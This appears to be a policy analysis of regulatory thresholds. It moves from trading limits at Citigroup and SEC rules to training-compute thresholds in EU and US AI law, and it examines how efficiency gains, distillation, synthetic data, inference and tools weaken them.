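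The firm already blocked orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume if they bypassed its selling algorithms. The FCA found that this limit, though very generous, would have stopped all 349 orders in the basket, whereas the blocks on value and share count stopped only 58. An order for a small company's shares could be worth much less than $2 billion and still exceed a day's trading.

The firm applied a stricter limit of 30% to this basket, but only as a warning. Its internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override such warnings. The firm was measuring the right quantity that day, but this did not change the outcome.

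The new blocks would catch only gross errors. If the trader had mistakenly made the basket ten times too large, it would have been worth $580 million, and of the limits in the table, probably only the $100 million warning would have applied. The blocks are this lenient because the client's trade that morning was worth about $1.1 billion, and a desk that handles trades of that size can't work with a block set just above $58 million.

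Another of Citigroup's limits failed because it was out of date. The firm suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020 it raised the permitted move from 5% to 15% because the Covid-19 pandemic had made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed the figure for the next two years. On 2 May 2022 the limit suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA concluded that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales, and the firm went back to 5% four days after the incident.

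An order can meet a limit on value and still move the price, as an earlier mistake at the same firm showed. In May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The order was one and a half times the stock's average daily volume. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a €20 million limit on single orders, so staff split it in two. The first part, for 2 million shares, met the limit and went into the closing auction, but the second part and the matching sale did not reach it in time. The lone purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The 2 million shares were about 85% of average daily volume, so a 95% limit would also have allowed the purchase.

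### Counting shares or dollars, whichever comes first

One repair is to set limits in two units and apply the rule when an order or a trader exceeds either limit, which can also help outside finance. The SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) does this. It requires the most active traders to register so that SEC staff can reconstruct what happened in a market disturbance. A large trader is anyone whose transactions reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. Reaching the threshold doesn't stop any trades.

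The daily share and dollar limits are equivalent at $10 a share. A trader reaches the share limit first below that price and the dollar limit first above it. Someone trading a $200 stock becomes a large trader after 100,000 shares, whereas a rule that counted only shares would not apply until 2 million shares, or $400 million of trading. The dollar limit therefore caps how far a price rise or a stock split can loosen the rule.

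The same design can trigger too easily for very cheap shares. Trading two million shares at ten cents each in a day requires registration, even though they are worth only $200,000. An earlier version, which the SEC proposed in 1994 but never adopted, addressed this by counting 200,000 shares only if they were worth at least $2 million. Trades worth at least $10 million would have met the threshold regardless of the number of shares.

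The rule also prevents some ways of avoiding the count. Options count as the shares they cover, so 500 call options covering 100 shares each count as 50,000 shares. The rule adds purchases and sales together instead of subtracting one from the other, because heavy trading can affect the market even if the trader ends the day with no net position. A parent company must include the trading of the firms it controls.

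The rule adds up a trader's shares and dollars across the whole market but does not compare them with the trading volume of each stock. A person could buy 79,000 shares of Merrill Lynch's thinly traded stock, an entire day's volume, without reaching either daily limit unless the price was above about $253. The SEC set the limits at roughly 0.01% of the market's daily trading by volume and by value, but it wrote them as fixed numbers, so they become a smaller fraction of trading as the total grows.

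### A standard lot that depends on the price

Another fix still sets the limit in shares but adjusts it as the price changes. US exchanges have traditionally dealt in round lots of 100 shares, and the best prices they publish have generally left out smaller orders. One hundred shares cost $2,000 at $20 each but $200,000 at $2,000 each. An investor could therefore offer a better price for tens of thousands of dollars' worth of an expensive stock without that offer appearing as the best price.

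The SEC adopted a new definition of the round lot in 2020, and in *Regulation NMS* (2024) it brought the start date forward so that investors could see more of the smaller, better-priced orders. The definition took effect on 3 November 2025. A round lot is now 100 shares for stocks priced up to $250, 40 shares up to $1,000, 10 shares up to $10,000 and one share above that (Castaneda-Dawkins 2026, *Smaller round lots*, a study for the New York Stock Exchange).

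These steps keep the value of a lot within a much narrower range. For stocks priced between $250 and $10,000, a lot is now worth about $10,000 to $100,000. Under the old definition, it could be worth up to $1 million. The exchanges reassign lots each May and November, using average prices from March and September, so a stock that doubles in price in April can keep its old lot until November.

The new definition changed the lot size of 250 securities. Among actively traded stocks whose lot went from 100 shares to 10, the typical gap between the best published buying and selling prices narrowed from 0.49% of the price to 0.18%. The gap widened over the same period for comparison stocks priced just under $250, which kept the 100-share lot. Some of the narrowing must come from the definition, since the best published prices now include orders that used to be too small to count.

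Larger orders became more expensive. For stocks that went from 100 shares to 40, Castaneda-Dawkins estimates that the price gap an investor faced in filling a $100,000 order rose from 1.6% to 2.2%, while in the comparison group it hardly changed. These estimates compare only the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after it, so the lasting effect may differ.

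## Training compute as a stand-in for AI capability

Laws in the European Union and several US states use training compute as a stand-in for an AI model's capability, because nobody can test what a model can do until its developer has trained it. These laws aim to prevent large-scale damage to society, for instance from a model that helps people make biological weapons or break into computer systems.

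### How developers count training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, while it processes a lot of data. Most of this work is arithmetic on decimal numbers, and each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations, whereas a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

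Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week. Reaching $10^{25}$ operations in a week would take about 53,000 chips running at full speed, and more in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

A developer can also calculate the figure from the model's design. For most language models a good approximation is

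$C = 6ND$,

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the same figure.

Agreeing on what counts as training is harder. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They leave out test runs and everything that comes later, such as fine-tuning on selected examples. The EU's AI Act suggests a broader count that includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new model if the fine-tuning alone took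 more than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pre-training compute. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and many firms may fine-tune the same model, so a regulator who included it would have to keep recounting. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Counting only pre-training can therefore miss large gains in capability even when it leaves out very little compute. Reasoning training has since increased the amount of compute used after pre-training.

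### Why compute seemed a good sign of capability

The case for compute rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes. They relate compute to *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. A simple version is

$L = E + AC^{-\alpha}$,

where $L$ is the loss, $E$ is the part that no amount of compute can remove, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to the results. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, for example, ten times more compute removes about 11% of the removable loss. The formula holds for a given way of training, and a better method changes the constants.

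Capability generally rises as loss falls, but not always smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, could barely do arithmetic, but accuracy rose well above chance at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ training operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual improvement. Such marking is often appropriate, though, because a nearly correct answer to a sum is still wrong. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them up further.

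The last step, from capability to risk, is even less reliable, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well others can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler accept that, with all three steps combined, compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

Some defend training compute as an imperfect stand-in for capability because developers can calculate it early and outsiders can check it. A company that rents out computers can see how much compute a customer uses without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also hard to game in one respect. A developer could deliberately lower a model's test score while keeping its abilities, but cutting compute without improving the training method makes the model worse.

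Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a $10^{25}$ run and about $70 million for a $10^{26}$ run, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. They conclude that regulators should use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that the precautions each model needs should then depend on tests of the model itself.

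### The compute lines in law

The European Union uses $10^{25}$ operations, while US rules have mostly used $10^{26}$.

| Rule | Compute line | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | In force | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | $10^{26}$ | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Notify the government of training, report on security, share the results of safety tests |
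| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

Under the EU law, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which triggers the other duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company that breaches these duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

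The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California and New York laws with a similar one in Illinois. All three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and their heaviest duties apply only to developers that also meet a revenue test.

None of these thresholds bans training a model. A false alarm means some paperwork and testing for the developer, so a crude measure like training compute is easier to tolerate than it would be for a ban. A dangerous model that falls below the thresholds may get no official scrutiny.

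### Growing budgets push more models over the line

According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Other projects will therefore soon reach a fixed compute threshold that only the largest can reach now.

The number of models that reach the EU's threshold has grown quickly. Epoch AI lists 33 at or above $10^{25}$ FLOP, only four of which came out in 2023, the year EU negotiators settled on that figure. The newest are from mid-2025, so the total must now be higher. Some reports from spring 2026 put it at 12 and others at over 30, perhaps because some counted companies, since the 33 models come from 12 developers. Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic and Grok-3 from xAI are the only listed models with estimates above $10^{26}$ FLOP.

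Epoch AI projects that the number of models above the US threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP will also grow, from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which could make the threshold difficult to use after a few years.

These counts are less certain than one would expect from the case for using compute. Many developers keep their figures secret, so Epoch often has to infer compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, took $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, but the estimate from its scores was $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, which would have wrongly placed it above the EU's line. Epoch lists 22 further models that it believes are below $10^{25}$ but cannot rule out. Outsiders without the developer's records are often guessing, but a regulator who can demand those records would get much more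 accurate figures.

Growth in training compute has also been uneven. Epoch AI's estimates imply a 22-fold increase from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok-3 in February 2025, somewhat faster than fourfold a year. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI cut back because it focused on later stages of training with a smaller model. Spending on compute is still growing quickly, by fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although that spending also covers serving users.

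Many models now exceed the compute threshold, and whether that is a fault depends on what legislators wanted the threshold to do. If they feared any model as capable as those that took $10^{25}$ operations to train in 2023, then most of the models that have since crossed the threshold belong above it. There are more hazards, and the regulator needs more inspectors. But if the threshold was supposed to identify the frontier (the few most advanced models, whose dangers nobody has yet explored), it is now too broad, because it also covers models that many people have used for years without disaster.

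Heim and Koessler accept the second argument for raising a threshold. They say that if experience shows that models just above it pose little risk, regulators should raise it and concentrate on newer models. They add that cheaper computing lets smaller firms cross a fixed threshold. The computation a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, so a $10^{25}$-operation training run that cost $7 million would cost about half as much two years later.

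### Better methods let capable models fall below it

Meanwhile, developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, by improving the design of the model, the training procedure or the use of data. Suppose this halves the compute needed for a fixed level of capability every $h$ months. If that level originally took $C_0$ operations, then after $t$ months it takes

$C(t) = C_0 / 2^{t/h}$.

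With $h = 8$ and $t = 32$, the compute needed halves four times, so a capability that once took $10^{25}$ operations takes a sixteenth of that, or $6.25 \times 10^{23}$. A system with this capability would fall below a limit of $10^{25}$ unless its developer used far more compute than necessary. In the simple model, the conversion factor has risen sixteenfold, so the limit would have to fall to a sixteenth of its original value to cover the same capability.

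Growth in training budgets does not cancel this drift. At fourfold a year, the largest training runs grow about 40-fold in the same 32 months. A limit that started level with the largest runs would then be one-fortieth of the compute they use, but 16 times the compute needed for the capability that first caused concern. A single limit cannot both track the frontier, which would require raising it to $4 \times 10^{26}$, and keep catching the original capability, which would require lowering it to $6.25 \times 10^{23}$.

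The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the compute it needs, because each operation also becomes cheaper. At the rates above, a capability that cost $7 million in rented chips would cost roughly $180,000 after 32 months. Compute thresholds are meant to exempt small developers, but by then small developers could afford the capability the threshold was written to cover.

### How fast the halving is

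The answer depends heavily on $h$. The eight-month figure for language models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives nine months. More recent estimates span a much wider range than that interval.

One of the lower estimates of progress comes from a public contest to train small language models quickly. With data and model size held fixed, methods improved about 1.6-fold a year, a halving time of about 18 months.

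| Halving time | Compute after 32 months for a capability that took $10^{25}$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 3.4-fold |
| 14 months | $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 4.9-fold |
| 9 months | $8.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 12-fold |
| 8 months | $6.25 \times 10^{23}$ | 16-fold |
| 5 months | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 84-fold |

At the fast end, one comparison suggests that the compute later developers need to match an existing test score falls by a factor of up to 60 a year. Over 32 months, that rate would reduce $10^{25}$ to less than $2 \times 10^{20}$, or about a week on one A100 chip, which is hard to believe. The rate may describe a short burst of catching up, helped by distillation (training on the output of a stronger model), but it can't have held for the whole period.

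Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the calculation that AI companies probably use. In the example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the new model, so the efficiency gain is about threefold. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold gains a year come from calculations of this kind.

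But some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's example, a new design saves hardly any compute at $10^{20}$ operations but is four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If the company trains with its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the gain is only 2.5-fold. The relevant saving for a legal limit is how much less compute a developer needs to reach an old capability. A company's estimate from its largest runs will tend to exaggerate that saving. The formula assumes an equal saving at every scale, so it becomes less reliable the further below $10^{25}$ it is applied.

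Even if the compute needed to reach a given capability halves only every 18 months, a fixed threshold lets through capabilities that it would have caught less than three years earlier. The threshold is now somewhere between several times and nearly a hundred times too high for its original purpose.

### Claude models below $10^{26}$

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the clearest evidence so far that this has happened to the US threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that company co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took much less. He said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, and that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed.

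The statement gave no figure for any single model. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, so a narrow way of counting doesn't explain the figure. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models could still exceed $10^{26}$, since the claim covers only most of the year's releases. Anthropic would then still count as a frontier developer in California, but duties that apply to particular models would not cover the smaller ones. According to McCandlish, an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was already outside the rules because they relied on the $10^{26}$ threshold.

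Together with Epoch's list, the statement also shows that the limit sorts models in the wrong order. Epoch puts Grok-3, from early 2025, at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$. Under a $10^{26}$ limit, it counts as a frontier model, while Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 do not. Changing the number can't correct this, because any limit low enough to include the newer models also includes the older one. The conversion factor differs between developers as well as over time, much as it did between the wooden and concrete workshops.

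Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a limit of $10^{25}$ operations for large developers. The formula gives a similar limit. If the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months, so a capability that took $10^{26}$ operations when the executive order appeared in October 2023 would have taken $10^{25}$ by January 2026. With a 14-month halving time, the same fall would take until late 2027. McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, although the claim of greater efficiency also promotes the company.

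### OpenAI's loss since early 2026

If efficiency is improving faster than before, a limit will go out of date sooner than past halving times suggest. The best public evidence on this is Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, hoping that developers would adopt loss as a basis for shared safety standards.

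*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports the loss of 13 models, each tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, fitted two straight lines to the data. The first line shows the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. The second, which starts in February 2026, shows it falling by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

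In the scaling law, loss falls when a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently, so loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast. *Effective compute* combines both effects. It is the amount of compute that the old methods would have needed to reach the same loss. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing by half each year, making the loss fall seven times as fast from a similar level would take growth of about 17-fold a year, because $1.5^7$ is about 17. OpenAI could achieve that each year with 17 times as much compute, methods 17 times as efficient, or a combination of smaller increases in both. To distinguish these cases, readers would need OpenAI to publish each model's training compute as well as its loss.

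Under the scaling law, steady growth in effective compute makes loss fall more and more slowly, because less removable loss remains. A sharp acceleration therefore means that computation, efficiency or both began growing much faster, unless the measurement is at fault.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong comment, offers an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and the model that arrived around March 2026 combined two years of research with a long-delayed increase in compute. On this account the methods improved at an ordinary pace, but their effect on the loss appeared all at once. Averaging over the whole period makes the break look smaller. The two slopes imply a total fall of about 0.19 in roughly four years, or just under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. That may be a better guide to the long-run trend than either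 slope, though gw presents the explanation as the one to beat and does not claim to have proved it.

The measurement has weaknesses too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss, and that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this produced the break, and a small sample would be unlikely to cause such a large change at one point. But the figures come from one company's models and code, so they are weak evidence about efficiency elsewhere.

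Progress before 2026 also looks slow partly because loss misses some gains in capability. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss cannot register such gains because it is measured before reinforcement learning begins. A halving time based on loss would therefore miss them too, and would make a compute limit seem to become outdated more slowly than it does.

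## AI capability that training compute does not count

OpenAI's loss figures missed the gains that came after pre-training, and a limit on training compute can miss many of them too. Better methods make such a limit drift, but developers also get capability from computing that no rule counts toward the total and from software that involves no training. Both are coverage gaps, represented by $u$ in the model $H = kx + u$.

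In a joint 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described the main gaps. They estimated that pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, so counting only pre-training left little out. Developers have since come to rely on several methods besides pre-training.

### What the counting rules include

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate training compute for the $10^{25}$ limit. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers should generally count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular everything that directly changes its parameters. They may estimate the total by any method they judge accurate to within 30%. The Commission also lists what they can leave out,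 such as safety tests and experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them.

The US executive order of 2023 used a narrower count, which the Epoch AI and DeepMind writers describe as pre-training plus post-training.

| Source of capability | EU guidelines | US executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Counted | Counted |
| Training a larger model that the new one imitates | Not counted | Not counted |
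| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not counted |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training reward models | Not counted | Not counted |
| Computing spent when people use the model | Not counted | Not counted |
| Tools and software around the model | Not counted | Not counted |

### Reasoning training

Reasoning training rewards a model for solving problems correctly, and the model learns to work through long chains of steps before it answers. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers compared GPT-4o with o1-high, an OpenAI reasoning model set to its highest level of effort. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the most difficult part of MATH, a set of competition problems. The writers think the extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute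 as GPT-4o's pre-training. Using that 10% for more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores, because in the scaling law, with an exponent of 0.05, it would remove only about half a per cent of the loss that training can remove.

This evidence dates from 2025 and rests on estimates. OpenAI had not published the compute behind o1-high, and the writers were not certain that the company had built it from GPT-4o. The comparison also mixes two effects, because o1-high has had more training and uses more compute on each answer. A second example follows one model through its training, so its starting point is known. R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 10% on a 2024 US mathematics competition when its reasoning training began and 71% after 8,000 steps. That training used about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training.

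Both counts cover reasoning training, but they add its operations to those of pre-training even though the two improve a model's ability by very different amounts per operation. By adding reasoning training, a developer can raise the count by a tenth and improve the model far more than the same amount of extra pre-training would.

In 2025, the compute developers used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would go from a tenth of pre-training compute to matching it in less than half a year, after which it could grow no faster than the companies' total computing. This growth also adds to the compute counted toward the limit, which should make the limit harder to stay under. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models still stayed below the US limit of $10^{26}$, even with reinforcement learning included.

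### Extra training by another company

A different rule applies when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification changes the model significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

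Both reasoning examples used less than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that repeated DeepSeek's step on someone else's model, using a fifth of the original compute, could greatly improve the model's mathematical ability without becoming the model's provider. The Commission reasonably expects a modification that uses more than a third to make a significant difference, but much smaller modifications can too.

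The rule also creates a gap just under the limit. Suppose one company trains a model with $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and another adds $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations of reasoning training. A single company that did both would reach $1.15 \times 10^{25}$ and have to notify the Commission. But the first company stays below $10^{25}$ and the second adds less than a third of the original compute, so under the rough test neither has to notify it. The Commission could still decide that the second company had changed the model significantly, but it would first have to learn of the modification.

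### Capability inherited from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carry more information than the text alone. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's measured ability with 3% of the compute. Both models were tiny by current standards, so this ratio may not hold for large ones. Distillation is now common in frontier AI development. Meta, for instance, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger model, Behemoth.

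The European guidelines explicitly exclude the compute used to train a teacher model from its student's total. If the teacher takes $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train and the student takes $2 \times 10^{24}$, the student's total is a fifth of the limit, even though much of its ability came from the teacher's training.

A student model's own training compute understates what it can do, but adding the teacher's compute would overstate it, often by a lot. One teacher can have dozens of students, some small enough to run on a phone, and every one would then count as a model trained with more than $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

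### Synthetic data and reward models

Synthetic data is training material that AI models have written. Producing it can take a substantial share of the compute budget. Microsoft's phi-4 learned from an unusually large amount of synthetic data, and researchers at Epoch AI and DeepMind estimate that producing it took about 25% as much compute as pre-training.

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the European rule requires it to count the compute used to generate all 100. The rule leaves out the compute used to train the generating model, even though that training made the model good enough to produce useful samples. Data from a very strong model therefore adds little more to the count than data from a mediocre model of the same size.

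Developers can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they often can't tell it apart from other text on the internet. A developer close to the limit could therefore publish its own dataset and not count the compute used to generate it. Gaming the limit this way would also let rivals use the data.

Some uses of AI in preparing training material are hard to classify. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had other models build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Models can also sort and filter human writing, which improves the data without generating new text.

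Reward models score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and better scoring produces a better model. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a general-purpose answer checker for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The European guidelines do not count the compute used to train reward models. Companies rarely publish that figure, so it is hard to estimate how much compute is left out.

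### Computing spent on each answer

The European count stops at deployment. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the EU and US thresholds do not address inference, the computing a model does when people use it. More inference can make the same model more capable by letting it reason longer before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) reports that each tenfold increase in inference computing often adds a similar number of percentage points to accuracy.

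Repeated attempts are especially powerful when success is easy to check. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Someone also has to recognise the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof, and a hacker can tell at once whether an attack has worked, but testing a recipe for a biological weapon takes laboratory work. Repeated attempts, which training compute does not count, are therefore likely to help more with cyberattacks than with biological weapons.

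Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent, none of which training compute counts. OpenAI published no matching attempt with one agent, so nobody can say how much using many agents helped. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

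A rough calculation suggests that adding inference to the count would change it very little. Training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token, and generating text takes about $2N$. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents ran a model with 400 billion parameters and wrote 50 tokens a second for 88 hours. The model size and writing speed are invented but plausible. The agents would write about 160 billion tokens, using $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or roughly 1% of the EU's limit. Reading long documents could multiply that several times, but the total would still be small compared with a large training run.

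Adding up all users' inference compute would mostly measure how many people use a model. A chatbot that answers a billion simple questions is not more capable than one that spends the same compute on a single hard problem. The total would also be much larger than training compute alone, since popular models often use more compute serving users than they did in training.

### Tools and test conditions

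A developer can also make a model more capable by connecting it to other software. Claude Code, for example, gives Anthropic's models access to files, databases and programming tools. In the 2025 comparison by Epoch AI and DeepMind writers, OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, though its training was the same.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes the results from ARC Prize, which runs the test. The model's training compute was the same in both cases, but the gap between the two scores is about as large as the one between GPT-4o and o1-high on GPQA Diamond.

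The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose "models", a term that doesn't fit this kind of gain well. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that systems and agents might replace models as important sources of risk. Another company may build those systems months after the developer finished training the model.

### The modelled effect of a delay in pre-training

If pre-training were still the main source of new capability, delaying it should delay dangerous capability by a similar amount. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few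 months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a far smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, or about one day for every 14 to 21 days of postponed training. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic had also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept to that rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the group's model predicts that full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks.

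These are forecasts from a model with very uncertain inputs, and the group making them wants a much longer slowdown. A small effect doesn't mean that pre-training has become unimportant, because Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use better methods and make up much of the lost time. The estimate is better evidence that research continues to add capability while a large training run waits, and little of that research is counted in any model's training compute.

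### Hooker's argument against compute thresholds

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker considers compute thresholds shortsighted. As Ansari summarises the argument, it runs roughly as follows:

- A limit on training compute can control risk only if compute has a dependable relation to risk.
- That relation is unstable, because methods keep changing.
- It is also not monotonic, meaning that a model trained with more compute isn't always the riskier one.
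- Part of a model's capability comes from how people use it after training, which the limit ignores.
- A limit on training compute will therefore fail to pick out the riskiest models.

The evidence for the three factual premises is strong. The training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, Grok-3 used more compute than some better Claude models, and Astra's two scores came from one training run.

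The first premise is the weak point, because it assumes a threshold must do more than many defenders of thresholds expect. Heim and Koessler, for example, want to use the threshold only as an initial filter, followed by tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an AI bill in 2024, defends the same two-stage system. Regulators would test every model above the limit for dangerous capabilities and restrict only those the tests show to be dangerous.

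Transformer mainly argues that without a filter, somebody would have to run slow and expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no danger, and small companies could not afford it. The alternatives it considers, such as the number of users, the money spent or the demonstrated impact, track performance less well than compute does. Many are also available only after release, when the danger may already have arrived.

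### Whether a first filter survives the gaps

Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, so the gaps weaken this defence only when they leave a dangerous model below the limit, where nobody tests it.

Inference and tools undermine a training-compute limit less than Hooker's argument suggests when the underlying model is above the limit, because developers then have to test it. The tests have to allow for what users will do with the model, which may be difficult. A regulator who had tested Astra only with the standard setup would have underestimated it, and few regulators could afford a trial with 10,000 agents. Tests also go out of date as people build better tools. The EU partly addresses this by requiring developers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life. But these rules don't require anyone to test a model below the limit, however many copies someone runs.

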